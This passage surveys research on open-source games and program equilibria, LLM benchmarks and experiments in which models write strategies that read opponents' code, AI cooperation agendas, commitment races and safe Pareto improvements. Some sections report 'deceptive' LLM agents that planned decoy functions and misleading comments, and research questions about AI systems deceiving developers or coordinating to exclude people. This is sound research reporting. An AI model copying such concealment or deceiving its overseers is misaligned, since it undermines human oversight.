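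The Manifold rules also rewarded collusion between a contestant's own programs, which the theory leaves out. Contestants could enter up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that he should have entered two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else's, and then bet on the third.

### Predicting what a program will do

A language model may be able to work out what a program does instead of looking for keywords. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 Python strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library. The model reads one strategy and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to get the correct answer.

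A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so the tests also included two altered versions of the code. The masked version has no comments and uses meaningless class names. The obfuscated version replaces nearly all the names with meaningless strings.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
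| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, did best on all three versions. Removing the names lowered the best models' scores only slightly, so they were not just recalling what a well-known strategy does. Models did worse on the 85 strategies that use randomness. Some of those errors may come from the test rather than the models, since the correct answer for a randomised program can depend on chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

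SPARC does not test the hardest part of open-source games, which is predicting what happens when two programs reason about each other. Most of the computer scientists Critch and colleagues asked got this question wrong. In SPARC, the opponent always cooperates, so a model can answer by tracing ten rounds of one program.

### Rewriting programs between matches

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models play open-source games against each other. In each of ten "meta-rounds", two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The programs played a ten-round match. The researchers repeated the process ten times for each pairing.

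One of the two games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. The other game was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

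Each agent had one of three objectives. Some were told only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, and were reminded in their prompt that the opponent would later see their code.

This set-up departs from the theory, in which programmers choose without seeing each other's programs. Before writing a program, the model had seen the opponent's program from the previous meta-round, so it could design its own to beat one that the opponent might already have replaced. During the match, the programs could read each other's current code, as in the theory.

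In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent wrote a program that tried each possible move, predicted the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the work by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer on players who simulate each other. But the program based its predictions on a copy of the rule that the opponent had used in the previous meta-round, not on the opponent's current code, so it would have predicted badly if the opponent had changed that rule. The agent had planned to hide its reasoning behind a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program had neither.

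Programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first meta-round, when the models had no earlier program to study, and this reliance dropped sharply afterwards. The models still reacted to each other. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of later strategies as independent of the opponent's last program. The models adapted mostly by rewriting their programs, and less by having the programs read code during the match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

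Open source code probably explains little of these later programs' cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their program does without the opponent noticing, pure program equilibria produce only the outcomes of pure Nash equilibria in the original game. Programs that don't read each other's code are in much the same position, except that they can see past moves. Two tit-for-tat programs are not in equilibrium in a single ten-round match, because each earns 30 points but could earn 32 by defecting in the last round. The prospect of retaliation in the next meta-round could deter that defection, but not in the tenth and last meta-round, and the prompt included the number of the current meta-round.

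### Which objectives did well

All three kinds of agent scored highest against cooperative agents. Deceptive and purely score-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, according to GPT-4o, which served as the judge. Its judgements were based on each agent's description of its strategy as well as the code, so they may include some deception that the agent planned but never carried out.

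Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate how a population of the three types would evolve if more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the purely score-maximising agents took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. They suggest that cooperative agents did better in this game because tit for tat is easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires planning in space and time.

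They call the stable populations approximate program equilibria. This is a weaker claim than Tennenholtz's, because the calculation compares only three prompts given to one model, not every program a player could submit.

In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate when the opponent's code looks similar enough. The idea came from the similarity games that Oesterheld and co-authors studied in 2023. In ten matches of 20 rounds, programs written without coordination cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both programs had cooperated, both cooperated again 305 times out of 306.

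This shows that models can write programs that cooperate without being identical, but it is weak evidence that the programs cooperated because they were similar. The prompt suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would cooperate throughout. The prompt also suggested analyzing the opponent's code by counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT", which has the same weakness as the keyword checks in the human tournaments.

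### A language model in place of the proof search

Agents that learn together would benefit from reading each other's policies, but a neural network's policy is stored as millions of numbers that another network cannot easily interpret. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from this machine-learning problem in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, and wrote the policies as code for a language model to read. They describe this as a relaxed form of program equilibrium, in which the model's reading of the code replaces a formal proof about what the code does.

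Their method improves the two agents' programs in turn. For each agent, the model, again o4-mini, reads the other agent's code and writes a program in response. The researchers run the two programs together and give the model any error messages and a record of the play, which it uses to revise the program. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

| Task | Result |
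|---|---|
| Coordination game with three good matches, the best worth 3 to each player | Best outcome reached and kept |
| Climbing game: the best match is worth 11 to each player, but a near miss costs each 30 | Best outcome reached and kept |
| Penalty game: the best matches are worth 10 to each player, and some other choices carry a penalty | Best outcome reached after one update |
| Two agents gathering food that neither can collect alone | Unstable, with worse results in later updates |

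These tasks are all fully cooperative. In the first three games, both players always receive the same payoff, so neither could gain by cheating the other. Lin and colleagues explain FairBot and prove that two FairBots are in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but they did not test that game experimentally.

The language model reads the opponent's code while writing a policy, but the finished policy receives only the history of the game. In the climbing game, both final programs choose the first action every time. One of them contains a comment addressed to its partner, "Please keep playing 0", which the partner's program cannot read. The experiment shows that a model can write a good reply to another program. However, both players choosing the first action is already a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, so the result does not show that reading code makes new kinds of cooperation possible.

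### Learners that can predict each other

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) found that the more sophisticated reinforcement learning agents, which learn from the payoffs they receive, cooperated reliably in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they were transparent to each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this experiment as evidence that such agents do not reach cooperation, but that is true only of the simplest learners in it.

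Each of his agents could predict how its opponent would play against it and respond to the prediction. Like Oesterheld's ε-grounded program, each agent sometimes had to act without predicting, so that the chain of predictions would end. His agents had to do this at least once in a thousand moves. An agent's policy consisted of four probabilities: how often it predicted, how often it cooperated without predicting, how often it cooperated after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperated after predicting defection. The ε-grounded program was therefore one of the policies the agents could learn.

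A simple learner changes its own settings in whatever direction increases its expected payoff, treating its opponent's current settings as fixed. Two such learners always ended up defecting. They abandoned cooperation even when Hutter started them close to the ε-grounded program. If both agents mostly copy each other, a chance defection can set off more defections, so an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally. But as it moves towards unconditional cooperation, its opponent has less reason to cooperate.

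The more sophisticated learners expected their opponents to learn too. In the method known as LOLA, agent A changes *a* to increase V_A(*a*, *b*′), where

*b*′ = *b* + η × (the direction in *b* that increases V_B(*a*, *b*)).

The number η is the size of the step A expects B to take. Because *b*′ depends on *a*, A takes into account how its own policy affects what B learns. A can therefore teach B to cooperate by continuing to reward cooperation and punish defection.

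Each agent received 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. When both agents expected steps about three times as large as the opponent's actual steps, they averaged 29.8 after 1,000 updates. They learned policies similar but not identical to the ε-grounded program. With η close to zero, they behaved like simple learners and defected.

The same methods worked much less well in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each agent wants to go straight while the other swerves. Hutter kept the other payoffs the same but gave each agent −30 if both went straight. An agent with η = 3 averaged 33 against one with η = 1, which averaged about 10. Two agents with η = 3 averaged only 21 each, although they would have got 30 each if both had swerved. With large η and a commonly used approximation, each expected the other to swerve,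 and they could crash. Transparency and foresight helped in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents had one obvious outcome to aim for, but were less useful when each agent preferred a different outcome. Barasz and colleagues also left this problem unsolved.

### A setting from Tennenholtz and a name from Critch

The language-model experiments use Tennenholtz's setting and definition of equilibrium. The similarity experiment is also an attempt to make his code-matching program less fragile. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the work on cooperation by proof, but use none of its theorems and leave formal verification to future research. Lin and colleagues reproduce the FairBot argument, but their algorithm and results don't depend on it. Neither paper cites research on Newcomb's problem, FDT or UDT. The term "open-source game" does come from AI-safety research, through Critch.

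These experiments would probably have happened without AI-safety decision theory. A problem in machine learning led Lin and colleagues to the idea of using language models to interpret policies. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with publishing the idea first, and describe their own work as independent.

Hutter's work has a stronger technical connection to AI-safety decision theory, because his agents use the method from *Robust program equilibrium* to avoid predicting each other endlessly. His learning algorithms come from machine learning.

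The two language-model papers borrow only vocabulary and an argument from the work on modal agents, and their experiments do not use the argument. Their setting comes from Tennenholtz, who developed it independently of AI-safety decision theory. Hutter's work may derive indirectly from the forums, but the evidence for this is no stronger than the evidence that the ε-grounded program does.

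## Research agendas on cooperation and conflict between AI systems

Some researchers have written broad agendas on how AI systems might cooperate or fight, listing questions for others to work on. An agenda reuses few theorems, so the best evidence of its origins is which problems it includes and whose work it cites for them.

Three research agendas on cooperation and conflict between AI systems appeared in 2020. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out research for the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing disastrous conflict between very powerful AI systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) considered what technical research could lower the risk of human extinction. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a new field that would use AI research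 to help people and machines find ways to benefit each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) later wrote an agenda for game theory, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what can go wrong when many AI systems interact.

| Agenda | Main fields | Copies, source code and decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Clifton | International relations, game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning, decision theory | One of six research areas, plus parts of two others |
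| Critch and Krueger | AI, human–robot interaction, game theory | One of 29 research directions is about open-source games |
| Dafoe and colleagues | Multi-agent systems, machine learning, economics, political science | Commitment is one of four main topics, based on bargaining theory |
| Conitzer and Oesterheld | Game theory, philosophy | Three of six topics |
| Hammond and colleagues | Multi-agent learning, game theory, complex systems, security | Two of 40 research directions |

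### The failures they want to prevent

Clifton is concerned with AI whose effects would rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such systems, or people using them, could destroy enormous value through war, extortion or mutual defection. He expects AI systems to interact differently than people do because they may be better able to make credible commitments, rewrite themselves and model each other. Researchers in AI-safety decision theory had studied all three abilities, for example by considering an agent that rewrites itself before it is copied.

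Dafoe and colleagues start from missed opportunities to cooperate. For example, a driver in heavy traffic might make room for another car, but only if that car commits to crossing the lane instead of staying in it. They thought machine learning had paid too little attention to situations like this and too much to games such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

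Much AI safety research aims to make a single system do what its operators want. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a game called the Traveler's Dilemma to show why this may not be enough. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The lower choice determines the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus 4 if it alone chose the lower level, or plus 2 if both chose the same level. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by switching to 6. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each agent 2 and users the worst possible service. With more quality levels, the bonus becomes negligible compared with the quality at stake, but the result is the same.

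Hammond and colleagues distinguish failures to cooperate from harmful cooperation, such as collusion between pricing algorithms. Critch and Krueger arrange their research directions by how many people give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. They warn that even systems serving a single person could cause serious harm if they coordinate badly, for instance by consuming too much energy.

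### Commitment and the causes of war

Clifton and Dafoe et al. both take their account of commitment from political science. In 1995, James Fearon asked why rational states go to war when a settlement would spare both the costs. He gave three possible reasons: the states may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

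The two agendas also cite the same 2006 paper by Robert Powell, which casts doubt on the third reason. To illustrate Clifton's version of the argument with numbers, suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each. The first would win a war with probability 60%, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If they let a trusted simulation of the war decide who gets the whole territory, these values rise to 60 and 40. However, the country that loses the simulated war gets nothing, so it would gain by starting a real one. The problem of dividing the territory therefore becomes one of committing to the simulation's result.

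Dafoe and colleagues apply the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. The other player then does best by cooperating. This commitment is similar to FairBot's strategy, but Dafoe and colleagues draw on research into contracts, constitutions and relations between states. One of their examples is an agreement among American states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

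Clifton adds a concern from the AI-safety forums, the "commitment race", in which each side tries to bind itself to a threat before the other can. He compares this to a driver in a game of chicken visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

### Open-source games

Clifton takes the term "open-source games" from Critch and introduces the idea through Tennenholtz's code-matching program. He lists the work on cooperation by proof alongside papers by academic game theorists. He then asks when agents would want to reveal their code, and what happens if they can reveal only part of it. For example, two robots playing a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons might be able to read each other's programs but not check that the program controls the hand that presses the button. Clifton also suggests learning from the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to monitor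 military activity.

Critch and Krueger focus more on the relationship between an AI system and its developers. Developers can read a system's code and run it in simulations, whereas standard game theory assumes that players can think in private. Critch and Krueger compare this to Bob trying to deceive Alice, who can read his body language. Bob has a reason to change how he thinks as well as what he does, because Alice may notice him planning. They ask whether a powerful system could still learn to deceive its developers under these conditions. They cite Tennenholtz and Critch's theorem on limited proof searches. They also warn that this research could backfire if it helped AI systems coordinate with each other while excluding people.

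Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI, each with $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both spend locally, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000, because each also values the other's donation. But a fund that spends locally while the other gives to global warming gets 50,000, so the funds face a prisoner's dilemma. They might publish their code for unrelated reasons, such as donors' demands for transparency, and that could make cooperation possible.

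Hammond and colleagues list "mutual simulation and transparency" as one of five research directions on commitment and trust. Another is limiting agents' power to commit, because that power can also make threats credible.

### Copies and agents that never meet

The agendas differ most over whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what others will choose. Clifton devotes a section to this question, where he uses "acausal" for decision theories other than CDT. He cites Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares for FDT and similar theories, and Soares and Fallenstein for cases where decision theory leaves an agent open to blackmail.

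His main example comes from Hofstadter, by way of Oesterheld. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and answering D gives the sender $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent answers D, and an EDT agent answers C if it thinks the others are similar enough to itself. If the EDT agent thinks each of the others will make the same choice as it does with probability *r*, it expects 38*r* dollars from C and 5 + 38(1 − *r*) from D, so C is better when *r* is above about 57%.

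The argument does not require agents to communicate, so Clifton considers cooperation between agents too far apart in a very large universe to ever exchange a message. Because there might be vastly many such agents, he suggests that getting an AI's decision theory right could matter even more than giving it the right goals. This depends on several unsettled assumptions. Clifton says researchers would first need to explain what makes one agent's choice evidence about another's, which might be similar code or a history of making the same choices in a range of other problems. Agents would also need some way to learn about others they cannot observe.

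Clifton also discusses the programme's work on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows. For example, an agent that has its opponent's full code may still not be able to work out what the code will do. A 2016 paper by Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers proposed a way to assign probabilities to such facts, but Clifton notes that it has flaws when agents use it to make decisions.

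Conitzer and Oesterheld give separate sections to cooperation between copies and to self-locating beliefs, or beliefs about who, where or when one is. For example, a car's AI might wake up only in emergencies and keep no memory of them. If half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency each, and the other half are bad and cause two each, how likely is it that the driver is good when the AI wakes up? "Halfers" say 1/2, because half of all drivers are good. "Thirders" say 1/3, because good drivers account for only a third of all awakenings.

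Which answer leads to good decisions depends on the AI's decision theory. Suppose that on each awakening it can take a bet that pays *x* dollars if the driver is good and loses $1 if the driver is bad. If the driver is bad, the AI bets twice and loses $2, so always accepting is profitable on average only if *x* is more than 2. A thirder using CDT compares *x*/3 with 2/3 and gets this right. A halfer using EDT also gets it right, because it treats accepting now as evidence of accepting on the other awakening and so compares *x*/2 with a half chance of losing $2. A halfer using CDT would accept any *x* above 1, and a thirder using EDT would accept only if *x* is above 4. Conitzer and Oesterheld say this pairing of beliefs with decision theories holds only to a first approximation. They take the puzzle and most of the arguments about it from academic philosophy, not from AI-safety researchers.

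Hammond and colleagues also point out that software is easy to copy, but they conclude instead that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies, and that similar systems may all fail in the same way. They do list "evidential reasoning" as one of six research directions on conflict.

### Whether the broader agendas would look the same

Dafoe and colleagues would probably have written much the same agenda without AI-safety decision theory. Fearon's paper appeared in 1995 and Powell's in 2006, before that programme began. Besides commitment, the agenda's main topics are how agents understand one another, how they communicate and what institutions they need, all familiar subjects in social science and multi-agent research. The first draft dates from August 2019, before Clifton or Critch and Krueger had published their agendas. Dafoe and colleagues mention Critch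 and Krueger's agenda in a footnote, as a recent one from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation.

The dates do not rule out an earlier influence from the forums. But Dafoe and colleagues place the problem of making AI systems do what people intend largely outside their field, which takes agents' basic preferences as given. They are mainly interested in relations between parties whose preferences all count, and they draw on economics and political science to study them.

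The same case is harder to make for Hammond and colleagues' report. Clifton helped organise it, Oesterheld was a major contributor and Conitzer was an adviser. Clifton and Oesterheld had already written about evidential reasoning and mutual simulation, so they may well have added the report's headings on those subjects. But the report has 44 authors, who need not endorse all of it, and 38 of its 40 research directions cover other subjects, such as network security and markets. Without the programme, the report might have lacked those two headings, but its structure would probably have been the same.

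Shared contacts also link the earlier agendas. Clifton thanks Krueger for comments on drafts, along with Hutter, who ran the experiments on transparent learners, and Michael Dennis, who later wrote with Critch and Russell. The authors therefore probably knew about the problems the others were working on, but these contacts do not show where any particular problem came from.

Even the agendas closest to AI-safety decision theory rely heavily on other fields. Of the roughly 210 works Clifton cites, about a dozen are by MIRI researchers or Dai and deal with decision theory, logical uncertainty or cooperation between programs, while more than twenty are about war, threats or bargaining. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite about 90 works, of which about half a dozen come from MIRI researchers or build on their proofs. Clifton's agenda reflects priorities in 2020, and the Center on Long-Term Risk now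 refers readers to a separate page for its current ones.

Clifton's sections on acausal reasoning and logical uncertainty come directly from AI-safety decision theory, because they take up its open problems. The parts of the agendas on cooperation by proof also come from it, including some of Critch and Krueger's direction on open-source games. Conitzer and Oesterheld's sections on copies and self-locating beliefs draw more on philosophy. Dafoe and colleagues developed similar ideas independently in their agenda, as did Hammond and colleagues in most of their report.

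## Commitment, disclosure and safe Pareto improvements

In a dispute, an agent can often win by binding itself to a demand before its opponent does. If both agents bind themselves to incompatible demands, they may end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Several of the research agendas include the question of how to prevent such conflicts. The best-developed proposals still let agents make incompatible demands, but make the resulting conflict less harmful.

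### The race to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when it expects resisting to be worse, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. When two such agents meet, the first to commit therefore has the advantage.

Both agents would do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing early. An opponent's commitment can only influence an agent that knows about it, so an agent has a reason to commit before it learns of the opponent's commitment, even if the opponent committed first.

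Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullies, but define bullying by different standards of fair division. For example, suppose they must divide 100 units, and the second system can use at most 60. Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the two shares, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 62.5 and the second 37.5. If the first system insists on 62.5 and the second on 50, they demand 112.5 units in total. Each has committed to punishing what it considers bullying, so they go to war.

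The problem is especially acute for updateless agents. Because a UDT agent settles its whole policy in advance, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. This can protect an agent from blackmail, as in Soares and Fallenstein's virus example, but it also gives agents a reason to become updateless before they learn what others have committed to. Real agents cannot work out everything that follows from their policies, so they must decide how long to think before fixing them. They also cannot bluff if others can observe their reasoning. Kokotajlo credits Garrabrant, Dai and Demski with describing this version of the problem.

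Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early may make even a highly intelligent system act before it has thought enough to see the danger. He also expects software to make binding commitments more easily than people do, because it can alter its own code. His argument is informal, and he says he is not certain the problem is big.

The economist Thomas Schelling had set out the basic logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the option to concede, because the other side must then accept the demand or get no deal. He also recognised that two bargainers could commit to incompatible positions. Schelling's bargainers typically know whom they are facing and have to communicate their commitments, whereas Kokotajlo's agents may commit long before they meet, because others can predict their policies.

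### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed a way to make threats less harmful without having to win a race to commit first. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with an example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes her money and Bob suffers.

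Bob can instruct his agent in advance to treat a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would a threat to spend $100 on the advertisements. The agent then has a surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning money. Alice can threaten to burn her own money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

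Bob does not need to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him, as he would if he tried to buy her off. He also does not make her worse off, as he might by committing his agent never to give in. However, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, he would have changed his agent's response to ordinary threats, perhaps for the worse.

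### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021; journal version 2022) turned this idea into a general theory. In its main example, two countries want to annex a desert that contains oil. Each country's parliament (the principal) appoints a commission (the delegate) to decide what to do. Each delegate can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army.

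| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so by default both delegates raise one and play the game in the top left corner. If both demand the desert, they fight a war and each country gets −3. The parliaments do not know how likely war is, because the game has several equilibria and no agreed way to choose among them.

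They can agree to change their delegates' instructions. Neither delegate may raise an army, and both must treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war. The delegates then see this game:

| | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, no army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This has the same payoffs as the armed game, so the delegates should make the same choices as before. If the first country would have got the desert by default, it still does. But if both delegates demand it, the countries really get 1 each instead of −3. The new instructions therefore avoid the losses from war without anyone having to predict who would have won.

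Telling the delegates the true payoffs would not be safe. Demanding the desert without an army is worth 1 or 2, while refraining is worth 0 or 1, so both delegates would demand it and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have got the desert would then get 1 instead of 2.

Let Π(*G*) be the outcome when the delegates play a game *G*, and let **u** list the principals' true payoffs. A game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

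**u**(Π(*G*′)) ≥ **u**(Π(*G*)) with certainty.

The inequality must hold for every principal. In the desert example, the inequality follows from two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Two games are equivalent, or isomorphic, if you can turn one into the other by renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs, which means multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant.

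The size of the gain depends on what the delegates do. In the symmetric equilibrium of the armed game, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, which leads to war one time in 16. Each country's average payoff is 0.75 by default and 1 under the new instructions. If the delegates would never have gone to war, the countries gain nothing from the new instructions.

To make the agreement binding, each principal can submit a program that follows the new instructions if the other's program is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A principal that submits anything else gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement has a program equilibrium that implements it, provided the default gives each principal at least their minimax payoff.

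### When only one side changes its instructions

Bob adopts a surrogate goal without Alice's agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer give another unilateral example, in which two robots share a resource and each works on one of two projects. Robot 1 can steal the resource or use it as intended, and robot 2 can control access or leave it open. Stealing is always better for robot 1's owner, so robot 2 controls access, which slows both robots down.

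Robot 1's owner can forbid it from stealing and tell it to value each combination of projects as it did before. Robot 2 then does better by leaving access free. Since the choice between projects still has the same structure, the robots should make the same choices as before.

| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Owners' payoffs with stealing and control | Owners' payoffs under the new instructions |
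|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both owners gain at least 1 in every row. If robot 1's owner could commit first, that owner could get 5 by ordering the robot to work on project 2 without stealing. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may have committed itself to resist such a move, as people do when they refuse a bad deal out of a sense of fairness, but that the other side has less reason to resist a change that also benefits it.

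### Private information and conditional disclosure

Even agents that can make binding agreements may fight because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. The first country would win 80% of the time if it is strong and 40% of the time if it is weak, and only it knows which it is. The second thinks there is a 40% chance that the first is strong.

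War is worth 60 to the first country if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. If the second country offers 60, the first always accepts and the second keeps 40. If the second country offers 20, a weak first country accepts but a strong one fights. The first country is weak with probability 60%, so the low offer gives the second country 80 with probability 60% and otherwise 0, an average of 48. This is more than 40, so the second country makes the low offer and accepts a 40% chance of war.

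A strong country cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak country would make the same announcement. It might prove its strength by opening its bases to inspectors, but the inspectors could also find weaknesses to exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023) lets players condition disclosure on the other side's commitments. In the example, the first country's program would reveal its strength only to a program committed to using that information to set a fair offer. A strong country would then get 60 without a war. A weak one would still get 20, because the second country would assume that a country that didn't disclose its strength was weak. The second country's average would rise from 48 to 64.

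DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such devices can support efficient outcomes without a mediator. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this kind of commitment requires agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical.

### Would self-interested players adopt them?

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, principals cannot assign probabilities to what their delegates will do. A principal who could assign them might refuse a safe Pareto improvement in the hope of a better deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. In its example, two people's AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting.

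| What the two assistants choose | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

If each person expects the other's program to back down, both may submit programs that insist on their own favourite slot. The meeting then doesn't happen and both get 0. Each program is the best choice given its owner's mistaken beliefs, although the pair of programs is not a Nash equilibrium.

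DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program first computes what the two original programs would do. If the result is inefficient and both programs contain the same replacement for it, they carry out the replacement. Otherwise they do what the original programs would have done. In this example, the replacement could be slot 3, which gives each person a payoff of 1.

Adding this step cannot hurt a player as long as other programs don't punish the player for it. If renegotiation fails, the player gets the same payoff as without the step, and if it succeeds, the player gets at least as much. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have to assume that players are certain there will be no such punishment. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff with or without the step will include it. It remains an open question which realistic conditions would violate their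 assumptions about beliefs.

### Bargaining over the improvement

Players may agree that some safe Pareto improvement is worth having and still disagree about which one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken in which player 2 can also concede outright. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede by default, because swerving is always better for them. But the players get a total of only 6 when they avoid a crash in the ordinary way, so conceding gives them extra to share if they can pay each other.

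The two players first commit to real moves and payments that depend on the result of a game of chicken played with tokens, which are choices that have no effect by themselves. They then play the token game. If player 1 chooses "dare" and player 2 chooses "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3. If both choose "dare", a lottery decides whether they really crash or both swerve.

| Token outcome | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
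|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the token game is equivalent to the original. But the players could also agree to give player 1 two extra units in every outcome and player 2 none, or the reverse. Both agreements are also safe Pareto improvements, so the players have a new bargaining problem over which improvement to choose.

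Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, and made them larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because the players could redistribute the gains.

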